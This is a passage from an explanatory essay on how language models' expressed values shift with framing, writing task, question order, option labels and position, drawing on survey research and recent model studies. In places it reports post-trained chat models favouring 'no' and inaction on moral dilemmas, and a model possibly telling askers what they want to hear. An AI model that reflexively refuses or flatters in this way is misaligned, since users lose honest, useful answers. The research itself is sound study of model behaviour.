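A rise from 50% to 67% gives a weight of 5, and a rise from 50% to 90% gives a weight of 40. If each question gets its own weight, the account can't be tested. But if we hold the weight at 5, the account predicts that the model will go from 10% to 40% on another question, and an answer of 15% would count against it. Because n is also unknown, it may take two questions to determine n and w, and a third to test the account.

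A researcher can also fix part of the explanation, the direction of the predicted shift, before collecting any answers. People who haven't seen the model's answers can judge which side each reminder favours and which questions it bears on, and the researcher can then assign reminders at random. This doesn't show that the model used the reminder. Haiku, for example, drove over nearly all the animals even when its prompt included "morality".

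This requires a measure of salience other than the answer. One option is to have the model list its considerations in one set of conversations and answer directly in another, with the same prompts. If the balance of each list predicts the direct answers, the lists are informative, and no answer can have shaped them because the model wrote them in separate conversations.

A researcher could also use unrelated texts to find a direction in the model's activations that represents, for example, injury to a child, then measure how active it is just before the model answers a question about fireworks. If the model supports a ban more when the direction is more active, and removing the direction reduces that support, it would be hard to call the explanation circular. This method takes more work, and a direction that seems to represent injury may also encode information about who is speaking.

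Lists are much easier to collect, but a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. If the model answers first and explains afterwards, the explanation can't have affected the answer. The model generates the explanation from text that already includes the answer, and writers usually defend an opinion after stating it. Post-training may strengthen this tendency if raters like explanations that sound sensible.

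Reasons the model writes before answering can influence the answer, but they can be incomplete. A preference for the letter "A" could decide a close choice without appearing in the reasoning. The reasoning can also include points that made no difference, as when DeepSeek V3.1 considered that it might be meant to avoid the animals and then drove on.

Researchers can partly check whether a stated reason affects the answer by editing the reasoning. They delete the reason, or replace it with its opposite, and let the model finish from there. If the answer changes, the reason mattered. If it doesn't, the reason may have had no influence, or the remaining reasons may have been enough without it.

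### When the character decides what is salient

The simulator and consideration-sampling accounts could both be right about different steps. The model might infer who is speaking, and that character might then determine which considerations are salient. A police officer thinks of injuries without a reminder, while a punk musician thinks first of being told what to do. The formula for characters needs only a small change:

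P(answer | prompt) = Σ_c P(c | prompt) × P(answer | c, prompt).

The prompt now appears in the last term, so it can affect an answer by changing the likely speaker or by giving the same speaker something to think about.

In the earlier interview example, the speaker is the officer with probability 90% and the musician with probability 10%, and support for a fireworks ban is 64%. Assume that each character answers by drawing one consideration from a store with a total weight of 10, and that a report of an injured child adds a weight of 5 in favor of the ban. The officer's support then rises from 70% to 80%, and the musician's from 10% to 40%, so overall support becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 76%. The chance that the model says pupils should use teachers' first names stays at 24%, assuming the report gives no evidence about who is speaking.

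Putting the line of swearing back in makes the odds 60% to 40%. Support for the ban is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 64%, the same as at the start. The swearing and the injury report have pushed support in opposite directions and happen to cancel, so anyone who looked only at this answer would wrongly conclude that the model had a stable view on fireworks. The change is visible in the question about teachers, where support for first names has risen to 36%.

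Even a model that nearly always plays the same assistant will look as if it has a fixed value, as the trait account describes, only on questions where most of that assistant's considerations support the same answer. The same model's answer could be easy to change on a question where the considerations are more evenly balanced.

Combining the accounts makes the circularity worse because it gives the researcher more to adjust. Any shift that a change of speaker doesn't explain can be attributed to a change in salience, and vice versa. The researcher can avoid this by estimating the speaker from answers that the added consideration doesn't affect. In the example, the rise in support for first names implies probabilities of 60% and 40% for the two characters, which alone would put support for the ban at 46%. The observed figure is 64%, so the injury report must account for the remaining 18 points.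 One unrelated question is enough for this calculation when there are only two possible characters. A real model may have many more, in which case the researcher needs many unrelated questions and some evidence that the characters differ on them.

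## When does the framing of a task change the values a model expresses?

Outside experiments, a value question usually comes up as part of a job, such as writing an article that has to favour one country or cause over another. Trhlik and colleagues call this job the deployment context and collected more than 1.2 million choices to see how much it matters. They put the same questions to the same models in five settings, so their results bear on several of the predictions that separate the three accounts.

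The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In four of the settings, a line at the top of the prompt told the model it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video-blog script. A line after the two options told it to reason within that task before choosing, and it had up to 768 tokens to do so. The fifth setting, called neutral, contained only the question. No prompt assigned the model a persona, although a video-blog script has to be in the first person. When the researchers made the models answer in a single token instead, they saw the same general patterns, so the effect of the settings doesn't depend entirely on what a model writes before it answers.

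In one half of the study, the models compared 15 countries on six questions. Four were subjective: which country has better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people or a more interesting culture. Two were factual: which is more democratic, and which has a higher life expectancy. For each model and question, the researchers tested whether the choices differed between each pair of settings. The difference was significant in 37% of the 300 tests, and also in 37% of the tests on Llama-3.3-70B alone.

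They also tried smaller changes on Llama-3.3-70B. Paraphrasing the question made a significant difference in 3 of 30 tests (10%), and changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150 (5%). About 5% of such tests come out significant by chance, so there is no sign that temperature affected which countries the model favoured, and the paraphrasing result could also be chance. Under the trait account, error can explain effects this small, but it can't explain the effect of the writing task.

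### Stable rankings and unstable exchange rates

In the other half of the study, the models chose between the fifty outcomes, which covered human life, money, animals, world events, the power of AI systems and the model's own fate. Trhlik and colleagues fitted a separate set of utilities for each setting. The rankings from any two settings had an average correlation of 0.96, which suggests that values were stable overall, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of settings.

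Both figures can be true because a rank correlation barely registers small moves. If dᵢ is the number of places that outcome i moves, and there are n outcomes, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

If all fifty outcomes swapped places with a neighbour, ρ would still be 0.998. A correlation of 0.96 allows a typical move of about four places. The correlation stays high because the categories are far apart. Models prefer saving a life to receiving money, and receiving money to being in debt, whatever they are writing.

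A move of four places matters more within a category. The human-life category has only 14 outcomes (preventing one death or adding one year of life in each of seven regions). The correlation for Qwen within this category fell to 0.42 between the two settings that differed most. The 60.8% figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because each outcome had ten pairs of settings in which its rank could change. For a single pair, 21.9% of outcomes changed rank significantly.

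Exchange rates can change even when no outcome changes rank. Here an exchange rate is the ratio of two outcomes' utilities, with the utility of "no change" set at zero. *Utility Engineering* instead uses a number of lives read off a curve. Suppose preventing a death has a utility of 2 and saving 100 bees has a utility of 0.4, a ratio of 5. If the utility of saving the bees falls to 0.16 in another setting, the ratio rises to 12.5, although the ranking of outcomes may stay the same.

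For the median pair of outcomes, the highest of the five exchange rates was 2.47 times the lowest, while the typical difference between two settings was 1.55-fold. Outcomes with utilities near zero probably account for the largest swings, since a small change in the denominator can change the ratio a lot. But the rate between human life and one million or one hundred million dollars still varied about 1.9-fold, even though the denominator was a large sum of money. So a company could rely on a model to value lives above money in any of these settings, but not to give a life the same dollar value in each.

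### Do the shifts fit the predictions?

If a model answers from a sample of considerations, its answers should change most on questions where it has considerations on both sides. Subjective questions seem more likely than factual ones to fit that description, and Trhlik and colleagues found significant differences in 40% of tests on subjective questions and 31% on factual ones. That gap is small enough to be due to chance. The difference was clearer in a separate test of each country's rank, where 89.3% of countries changed rank between at least two settings on a subjective question, compared with 51.3% on a factual one.

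The pattern has exceptions. Sonnet 4.6 moved more on the factual questions. Its choices about which country is more democratic differed in eight of ten comparisons between settings, and its choices about life expectancy differed in six, while no subjective question exceeded five. Llama-3.1-8B showed no significant differences on which country has more beautiful people, a highly subjective question, and Mistral showed only one. Subjectivity is also a poor measure of ambivalence. A model could have a one-sided view on a matter of taste, or be ambivalent about how to weigh elections against civil liberties when it judges how democratic a country is.

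Among the fifty outcomes, rankings of world events such as nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease were the steadiest. They changed significantly in 7% of tests, compared with 24% for human life and 34% for animals. Few models can be ambivalent about nuclear war, so this result fits the prediction better. But answers to one-sided questions are hard to change by any means, and all three accounts would allow for that.

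Surprisingly, Sonnet 4.6 ranked being in debt higher when it was writing a Reddit post than in other settings. The model may have been choosing material that would make a better post, such as owing a fortune, rather than expressing a preference about money. It seems unlikely that the Reddit setting made the advantages of debt more salient. Other choices in the study could also reflect what makes a better piece of writing, because the prompt asks the model to choose as part of the writing.

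All five models also shared some shifts. Compared with its own average, each favoured the Global South more in the video script and the Global North more in the neutral setting. On the consideration-sampling account, a video blog makes food, music and travel salient, and these favour countries that do less well on wealth or institutions. On the simulator account, the models all infer a similar video blogger, who likes such places. Both accounts fit because the writing task changes both the likely speaker and the salient considerations. One could separate them by keeping the blogger the same and varying the considerations, for instance by setting one script in a night market and another in a hospital.

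The models' written reasoning might also help show whether their reasons changed between settings. In news articles, the models settled on an answer about halfway through, while in video scripts and the neutral setting they did so only in the final third. That difference in style doesn't show that the reasons changed, but Trhlik and colleagues have released the reasoning, so other researchers could count which reasons appear in each setting and test whether they predict the choices.

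### Why did the most capable model change most often?

Sonnet 4.6's country choices differed in 33 of 60 tests and Llama-3.1-8B's in 15. For the fifty outcomes, the figures were 33% and 12%. The pattern among these models is the reverse of the one among people, who generally give steadier answers if they follow politics closely.

Part of the difference may come from the test, which detects a change more easily in a model that answers consistently within each setting. The two models' outcomes moved about equally far on average, by 2.6 places for Sonnet and 2.7 for Llama, but Sonnet's moves were more often too regular to be chance. However, Sonnet's exchange rates did vary more. For the median pair, the highest rate was 3.68 times the lowest, compared with 1.69 times for Llama.

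The contrast with people may also be smaller than it looks. The finding about political awareness mostly concerns whether people repeat an answer months later, and a respondent who does so can still be easy to influence. In the small model of answering, a reminder moves an evenly divided respondent further if they draw nine considerations instead of one. If Sonnet averages over more considerations than Llama, it could be both more consistent within a setting and more responsive to a change of setting. The simulator account offers the simpler explanation that a more capable model is better at working out what a video blogger or a pupil would write. Neither explanation was a prediction made in advance.

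### What does a neutral question measure?

Trhlik and colleagues argue against treating the neutral setting as the model's real view and the other four as distortions of it. In the neutral setting, where a model got only the bare question, its reasoning was formal, much like a school essay, and more hedged than in any other setting. Its ranking of outcomes was also unusual. Rankings shifted most in comparisons that involved Reddit, and next most in those that involved the neutral setting. A study that uses only bare questions may therefore be measuring an outlier.

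We would expect this on the consideration-sampling account, because even a bare question makes some considerations salient, depending on its wording and the model's training. Survey researchers have no neutral questionnaire either, since even the first question comes from a particular interviewer in particular words.

The simulator account gives the neutral setting more significance. If post-training has taught a model to play one assistant, that assistant answers for itself when asked a bare question and writes in someone else's voice in the four writing tasks. The neutral answers could then be the best guide to the assistant's values even if they differ from the rest. But they would be a poor guide to what a newspaper gets when it uses the model to write articles, so the newspaper would do better to test the model on articles.

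The context also includes who is asking. Trhlik and colleagues cite Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a developer's report on the model's abilities and risks), which found that the model's choices between pairs of options shifted substantially with who was asking and how, though the test covered only a narrow scenario about welfare. As with the two polls on President Reagan, this has more than one possible explanation. A model could think of different considerations when a nurse asks, or it could tell the nurse what nurses want to hear. Comparing its answers to a nurse who favours assisted dying and a nurse who opposes it would help distinguish these explanations, since both nurses bring hospitals to mind but want different answers.

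### The same choice in different words

A school essay and a Reddit post are different tasks, so a model might have good reason to answer them differently. Equivalence framing mostly removes that reason, because it presents the same facts in different words. In an experiment reported by the psychology news site PsyPost, GPT-4 answered ten medical cases as 500 invented clinicians, each of whom saw two versions of every case. It recommended lung cancer surgery in 75% of answers when the case gave the survival rate, but in only 12% when the case gave the mortality rate for the same surgery.

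That gap of 63 percentage points is larger than the 50 points Tversky and Kahneman found between groups of people given the disease problem, but the comparison means little because the questions were different and GPT-4 is now an old model. As with people, the wording may change the answers by bringing up different reasons or by hinting at what the writer favours.

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave the same moral dilemmas to samples of people and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Some were everyday problems adapted from a Reddit forum, such as whether to leave an important call to help a roommate. The researchers asked about a course of action in one version and about its opposite in another, so a consistent respondent who said "yes" to one would say "no" to the other.

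404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that people's decisions differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points between the two wordings. The four models' decisions differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points, mostly because the models preferred to answer "no". In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

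This looks different from an exaggerated human framing effect. A reason to help a roommate applies however the question is worded, so an averaging respondent should give it some weight in both versions. If the models also had a strong reason against changing course, that could explain their choices about helping, but not a preference for the word "no", because answering "no" means doing something in half of the questions and refusing to do the same thing in the other half.

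*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes another experiment, in which Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version with post-training for chat strongly favoured both inaction and "no". The version with only pretraining did not, and neither did Centaur, which was trained further on data from psychology experiments. So these models probably did not learn the habit from human writing. On the simulator account, post-training could have caused the preference for inaction by making a cautious assistant more likely, but a cautious person wouldn't say "no" to both halves of a contradiction.

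### Does disagreement predict the effect of framing?

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested something closer to ambivalence. They wrote two versions of each of several hundred dilemmas. In one dilemma, you have badly injured a deer with your car, and a friend can put it down humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for your word, and the question is whether you will have them do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether you will stop them. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and be put down in the second. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias, although they don't claim that acting is morally better than not acting.

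To find the hard cases, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini answer every dilemma as five kinds of moral philosopher, including a utilitarian, who cares about the total good, and a Kantian, who cares about duties. They kept the 218 dilemmas in which at least one philosopher consistently favoured one outcome and another consistently favoured the opposite. Eight other models, answering as themselves, showed omission bias in 30% of these dilemmas on average, compared with 12% in a random sample of the discarded dilemmas. All eight models showed the difference, as did five that the researchers added later, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. Longer dilemmas did not produce the same effect, and dilemmas describing more kinds of harm produced only a little of it.

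This is better evidence than the comparison of subjective and factual questions, because Lee and colleagues measured disagreement separately from the answers they wanted to explain. The result resembles the finding that earlier questions mostly change the answers of people who have mixed feelings. It shows only that another model could find a principled case for each side, not that the tested models were ambivalent.

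Lee and colleagues also report that omission bias rose steadily with the number of different answer patterns among the five philosophers. That result is partly circular, because the measure of disagreement can already include some sensitivity to framing. There are only four patterns: "yes" to both versions, "no" to both, and the two ways of giving one of each. Only the last two are consistent, so if the philosophers produced three patterns, at least one of them must have changed sides when the wording changed.

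Eliminating omission bias doesn't necessarily make a model consistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "no" to both versions in only 6% of the 218 dilemmas, the lowest rate among the eight main models, but it answered "yes" to both in 23%, the highest rate. In that 23%, the wording still changed which outcome its answer favoured.

### What is in a "yes"?

A preference for "no" could be a preference for the word, for its position in the prompt, or for rejecting whatever the question proposes. The names of the options can also matter. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' judgements changed when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2".

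Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these effects in ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with more than 1.35 million answers to twenty dilemmas. Each dilemma sets a course that breaks a moral rule for the greater good against one that keeps to the rule. Huang asked whether the model approved of a course and whether it opposed it, and printed "yes" first in half of the prompts and "no" first in the others. For each order, let

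d = P(greater good, when "yes" expresses it) − P(greater good, when "no" expresses it).

A consistent model scores 0, and a model that always says "no" scores −1. If d₁ is the score with "yes" printed first and d₂ the score with "no" printed first, then

word effect = (d₁ + d₂)/2 and position effect = (d₁ − d₂)/2.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning switched off, had a d₁ of −0.91, the most extreme of any model, although Huang could not score all of its answers. It leaned strongly towards the word "no" (a word effect of −0.70) and more weakly towards whichever answer came last (a position effect of −0.21). Anyone who asked it only whether it approved of these actions would have concluded that it strictly followed moral rules.

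GPT-5.6 Luna would have passed the same check when it answered without reasoning, with a d₁ of just −0.08. But Huang also replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, and varied which letter meant "yes". Luna then favoured the letter that meant "yes", by 0.42 on the same scale. It tended to affirm both that it approved of a course of action and that it opposed it. In the yes/no version, a bias against the word "yes" probably cancelled this out. Balancing the order and wording of yes/no questions would not have revealed the problem.

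None of these pulls is a consideration, since the letter A is no reason to approve of anything. Yet they produce the pattern that the consideration-sampling account predicts for ambivalent questions. Huang had the models rate each course on numerical scales, which gave a position θ between −1 and 1 for each dilemma, and then fitted the probability of favouring the greater good as

p = σ((θ ± m)/s),

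where σ is the S-shaped logistic curve, m is the strength of the pull and s is how gradually the answer changes as θ changes. The sign of m depends on the wording. If m and s are both 0.2, a model with θ = 0 favours the greater good 73% of the time with one wording and 27% with the other. At θ = 0.8 the figures are 99% and 95%. The pull is the same in both cases, but it changes the answer much more when the model is undecided.

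The results of Lee and colleagues could come from a preference for answering "no" rather than from considerations. Models are probably close to undecided on dilemmas that divide philosophers, so even a mild preference will show in their answers.

The formula also shows how a model can look steadier than it is. GPT-5.4 mini, without reasoning, was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas and still showed almost no pull from the word "yes" or "no", which suggests that it is robust to that change. Gemini 3 Flash also had a small average effect, but it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas. The fit attributes its small average to two opposing pulls, a strong one towards the word "no" and a weaker one towards whichever answer came first. Saturation also helps hide these pulls, because the model had a clear preference on most of the dilemmas.

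### Naming an answer or giving a reason for it

A question can also favour an answer by naming it. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested this in nine open models with questions about law, finance and medicine. These questions have right answers, so the results measure accuracy, not values. But the study varied separately whether a question named an answer and whether it supplied a reason, which allows a comparison that the moral dilemmas don't.

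In one case, a user wants to bring a small claim against a chain that has closed its local shop, and the model must classify the problem. The right category is "courts" and a tempting wrong one is "consumer". Kim and colleagues call a framing root-level if the question only names a category, as in "Is this a consumer question?" A propositional-level framing instead supplies a premise, such as the user's dissatisfaction with the shop, and a global-level framing does both. The table shows how often two sizes of Llama 3.1 chose the right answer from several options when the framing pointed to a wrong one.

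| Level | What the framing adds | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Names a wrong answer | 34.3% | 61.0% |
| Propositional | Gives a premise for a wrong answer | 76.6% | 67.4% |
| Global | Does both | 39.3% | 58.9% |

Naming a wrong answer caused most of the loss in accuracy. Adding a reason for that answer, which is the difference between the root and global levels, made eight of the nine models slightly more accurate and only the 70B Llama less accurate. This is a problem for the consideration-sampling account, which predicts that a reason will make the answer it supports more likely. A defender could say that the premise only repeated a fact the model had already read, or that a weak reason drew attention to how poorly the wrong answer fitted. The models also had to answer at once, in at most 16 tokens, so they could not weigh the premise in writing.

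The high scores at the propositional level are harder to interpret. They exceed the 55% to 62% that models scored on neutral questions, and it would be odd if misleading premises helped that much. In Kim and colleagues' yes/no example for this level, the question still names the right category, and only the premise suggests a different one. If the multiple-choice questions also name the right category, that could explain the high scores.

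Kim and colleagues also scored a case as correct only if a model answered every version of it correctly. No model did this for any case in the yes/no format, but that was a very hard test to pass, since each case had at least 54 yes/no versions and the models answered only 52% to 61% of individual questions correctly, where guessing would give about 50%. The multiple-choice results are more informative. Accuracy on individual questions ranged from 48% to 60%, and the share of cases in which a model answered every version correctly ranged from 1% to 35%.

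Framing had less effect on what a simulated household robot did. When GPT-4.1 mini planned its actions, the robot completed 55% of its task on average after instructions that leaned the right way and 52% after instructions that leaned the wrong way. Frames also affect people's attitudes more than their behaviour, though a robot misreading an instruction is different from a voter ignoring a slogan.

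Larger models generally resisted misleading questions better. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in omission bias, which fell from 49% in the 8B version of Llama 3.1 to 11% in the 70B version, and also fell with size in the Gemma and Qwen families. But in the experiments with writing tasks, the 70B Llama changed its choices more often than the 8B one. A more capable model may be better at detecting both when two questions are the same and when the task has changed. If so, tests that use paraphrases will make each new generation of models look more consistent, even though their answers may still depend on whether they are writing an essay or a news article.

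## Do primes and earlier questions change a model's later answers?

In September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether they generally thought President Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and asked the same about Vice President Al Gore. Half heard the Clinton question first and half heard the Gore question first. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) uses the results as its main example. 50% said Clinton was honest and trustworthy when his question came first, and 57% did when it came second. For Gore, the figures were 68% first and 60% second. The gap between the two men was 18 points when each was asked about first and 3 points when each was asked about second.

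The consideration-sampling account can readily explain this, as it could the reporters experiment. Someone who has just thought of a reason to trust Gore may apply it to Clinton, the president he serves, and someone who has just thought about Clinton's scandals may hold them against Gore.

The poll also contains a less obvious pattern. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, puts the chance that someone said "yes" about one man and "no" about the other at 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other. This is an instance of the QQ ("quantum question") equality, which holds that two answers are equally likely to disagree in either order. If

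q = P(answers disagree, A asked first) − P(answers disagree, B asked first),

then the equality states that q = 0. Probability theory doesn't require this, because different people answer in each order and the earlier question can change the later answer.

Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, tested the equality on 72 datasets and found that it held closely. According to the science news service Inside Science, 70 of these were Gallup and Pew surveys and two were the researchers' own experiments. The equality failed, as the researchers had predicted, in a survey where a third question came between the two questions. Most of the 72 datasets are weak tests, because q has to be close to zero when order barely changes the answers. Only 17 had an order effect above 0.10 on the researchers' measure, but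 q stayed small in those too.

### What could produce the equality?

Wang and Busemeyer derived the equality from the mathematics of quantum measurement before they tested it. Their model doesn't assume that the brain is a quantum computer. It represents a person's belief as an arrow and each question as two axes at right angles, one for "yes" and one for "no". The closer the arrow is to an axis, the more likely the person is to give that answer. Answering turns the arrow onto that answer's axis, and it starts from there for the next question.

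In their simplest example, 70% of respondents say they trust Clinton when asked about him first, and 96% say they trust Gore when asked about him first. The two "yes" axes are 45° apart, so whichever answer a respondent gives about the first man, the chance of a "yes" about the second is 50%. The two answers therefore differ half the time in either order. For any angle θ between the axes, they differ with probability sin²θ in either order.

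The model predicts that someone who says "yes" about Clinton, answers the Gore question and then hears the Clinton question again would say "yes" only half the time. Real people usually repeat their first answer. Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues, including Busemeyer, showed in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (2014) that the standard quantum model can't produce both this kind of repetition and question-order effects at once.

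A habit of repeating answers can also produce the equality. Suppose people repeat their first answer 30% of the time, whatever the second question is, and otherwise answer the second question as if it had come first. When asked first, 50% say "yes" to A and 70% to B. If B comes second, its share of "yes" answers falls to 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 70% = 64%. Two unconnected answers would disagree half the time (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7), but only 70% of people give unconnected answers, so 35% disagree in either order.

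| | A asked first | B asked first |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to A | 50% | 56% |
| "Yes" to B | 64% | 70% |
| Answers disagree | 35% | 35% |

Kang proves that the equality holds in this model for any repetition rate and any starting percentages. The consideration-sampling account gives the same numbers if each answer rests on one consideration and, 30% of the time, the consideration behind the first answer comes to mind again and settles the second question the same way. But we would also get these numbers if 30% of people repeated their first answer just to look consistent.

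The account doesn't guarantee the equality, however, because Zaller and Feldman's axioms don't require reasons for "yes" to be as persistent as reasons for "no". If people repeat a "yes" 40% of the time and a "no" only 20% of the time, their answers disagree 37% of the time when A comes first and 33% when B does.

Simple repetition doesn't fully explain the human data either. It predicts that each shift is proportional to the gap between the two questions, as in the example, where B falls by 30% of the 20-point gap. Kang reports that Wang and colleagues tested this prediction and found a correlation of 0.04. Other researchers have since proposed non-quantum explanations. *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* discusses a class of models in which people sometimes repeat a choice. In *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*, Costello and Watts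 explain the equality with ordinary probability, random noise and priming by the earlier question. So even if a language model satisfied the equality perfectly, we couldn't infer how it arrives at its answers.

### Testing a language model

Kang tested the equality on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, with 18 pairs of questions. Ten pairs came from old surveys, including the one about Clinton and Gore. Three were old pairs with new names, such as Tony Blair and Gordon Brown, and five were new.

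Kang first asked the model one question and read the probabilities of the two permitted answers. Kang then wrote one of those answers into the conversation as the model's own reply, asked the second question and read the probabilities again, before doing the same with the other answer. If the model says "yes" to the first question with probability 80%, and its second answer would differ from the first 10% of the time after a "yes" and 30% of the time after a "no", the chance of disagreement is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 14%. Kang then repeated the procedure with the questions in reverse order. For 13 of the pairs, the letters A and B stood for the answers, so Kang tested both ways of assigning the letters and averaged the results.

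Question order had large effects. In one new pair, the probability of "yes" to one question rose from below 1% when that question came first to above 99% when it came second. Kang counted the equality as violated if q was more than 0.02 from zero, and 13 of the 18 pairs violated it.

These results don't establish that the model answers by a different process from people, because 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated. Kang counted a pair as saturated if the model gave over 99% of its probability to one answer in more than half of the pair's measurements. If a model is completely certain at every step, its two answers either always disagree or never disagree in a given order, so q can only be −1, 0 or 1. The equality then either holds exactly or fails by the largest possible amount.

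Even when the equality holds, the answers may look nothing like poll results. For one pair of questions about reciprocity, Qwen always answered "no" to both in one order. In the other order, it answered "yes" to both 39% of the time and "no" to both 61% of the time. Its two answers never disagreed in either order, so q was zero, even though the order substantially changed how it answered both questions.

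### Why is a saturated model unlike a population?

A poll can show 50% support because half the population is certain of "yes" and the other half is certain of "no". If a single model is certain of "yes", asking it a thousand times can't reproduce that split, because every answer comes from the same respondent. Raising the temperature makes that respondent's answers less predictable but doesn't add other respondents.

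Kang suggests that researchers could get real variety by combining several models or personas. A single persona was not enough, since seven of eight pairs were still saturated when Kang told Qwen to answer as an average adult American would have in the year of the original survey. This may be partly because "average" describes one typical respondent. The persona did change the answers, and in one pair q went from −0.01 to −1.00. Combining personas can also mislead, because a positive q for one and a negative q for another can cancel out and make the mixture look human.

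We don't know how common saturation is. Kang tested only one small model and doesn't claim that others behave the same way. GPT-5-mini can't have been saturated throughout Suchecki and Florès's experiment, because it often answered identical prompts differently.

Saturation creates two difficulties for the consideration-sampling account. When the answers don't vary, researchers can't use their spread to estimate how many considerations went into each one, as they might for a person. Also, Qwen often gave one answer with near-certainty and still switched to the other after a reminder. This is hard to explain if near-certainty means that nearly all the considerations favour one side, as it seems to, because a reminder should then make little difference.

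A defender of the sampling view can explain this by assuming a very large sample. In the simple model of answering, a respondent who draws 999 considerations from a store that is 55% favourable says "yes" 99.9% of the time. If an earlier question lowers the favourable share to 45%, the same respondent says "no" 99.9% of the time. But it seems unlikely that 999 separate reasons go into a language model's choice of a letter. If they don't, the sample size would only describe how concentrated the model's probability is on one answer, which post-training could affect without changing any of the model's reasons.

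The effect of the letters is harder to explain as a change in considerations. For 4 of the 13 pairs with letters, Kang's verdict on the equality depended on which answer was labeled A. For Clinton and Gore, q was −0.56 with one assignment and +0.92 with the other, so the average of 0.18 is far from both. Kang always listed A first, so reassigning the letters also changed the order of the answers, and either change could have caused the difference.

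### Question order and option order

On the consideration-sampling account, an earlier question may change the answer because it adds content to the prompt. An option-order effect is different because only the order of the possible answers changes. People show option-order effects too, tending to favour options near the start of a written list and near the end of a list read aloud.

Early studies of language models found strong effects of this kind. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Questioning the survey responses of LLMs* (2024) put questions from the American Community Survey to 43 models and found that the answers depended heavily on the order and labels of the options. For example, models tended to favour whichever option was labelled "A". Lindia Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) tested nine models for biases known from human surveys. The models mostly did not reproduce the human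 patterns, and they reacted to changes that don't affect people.

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) extended that work in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, using 62 questions from the World Values Survey. They asked nine models each question in its original form and in eleven altered forms, 25 times per form, for a total of 167,400 answers. One alteration reversed the order of the options, moving "very important" from the top of the list to the bottom. Each option kept its number, so this tested the effect of position separately from that of labels.

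All nine models chose the first option more often when it was moved to the end of the list. The increase ranged from 5% to 189% in eight of them, and Llama-3.1-8B chose it more than twenty times as often. Kang reports that a 2026 version of the study found the same bias in almost all of its 18 models. These models seem to favour the end of a list, whereas many of the earlier ones favoured the letter A, which normally comes first. Both findings can be true if labels and positions have separate effects, as Huang found they do in moral dilemmas.

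The accessibility axiom might explain a preference for the last option, because the model has just processed that option and reasons for it could be more salient. If so, the preference should weaken when a model writes down a reason for every option before choosing. Rupprecht and colleagues couldn't test this because they told the models to answer only with a label. It would be odd if recency made considerations count twenty times as much in one model and 5% more in another, though the models could hold different considerations. A learned habit of choosing the last item in a list seems at least as likely an explanation.

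Results from the same study suggest that saturation may not be limited to Qwen. Rupprecht and colleagues called a model fully robust on a question if its 25 answers had exactly the same distribution before and after an alteration. The two most robust models, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini-1.5-Pro, were often fully robust on more than half of the questions. If a model split its answers 60% to 40% between two options, two sets of 25 would match exactly only about 12% of the time. The models must therefore have given the same answer nearly every time to many of these questions. Saturation could explain this, but so could a low temperature.

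### When a model sees its own earlier answers

Many personality tests of language models start a new conversation for each question. *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead kept all the earlier questions and answers in the prompt while seven models answered a 120-item questionnaire. The simulator account predicts this will make answers more consistent.

Asking the items in one conversation mostly made the answers more consistent. When Sandhan and colleagues varied the order of the options over three runs, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same answer every time to 45% of the items when each was asked in a separate conversation, and to 91% when they were asked in one conversation. For both GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, the profile from the single conversation differed considerably from the profile from separate conversations. A model's answers can therefore be very consistent and still depend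 on how the conversation began.

They also changed the order of the questions, using a random order, grouping the questions by trait, or cycling through the traits. The two GPT models' profiles hardly changed, and research suggests that people's personality scores are similarly robust. Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B were much more sensitive, especially when the questions were grouped by trait. This sensitivity to grouping fits the consideration-sampling account, since a question about parties should bring up more considerations relevant to a question about making friends than to one about poetry. It also fits a tendency to copy recent answers, which would skew a trait's score more when its questions are adjacent.

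Another experiment shows how strong the copying can be. The models chose option (c), "neither accurate nor inaccurate", for only two or three of 120 items. When Sandhan and colleagues falsified the history so that every earlier answer was (c), the GPT models chose it for 30 to 35 items, while Gemini and Llama switched to it completely.

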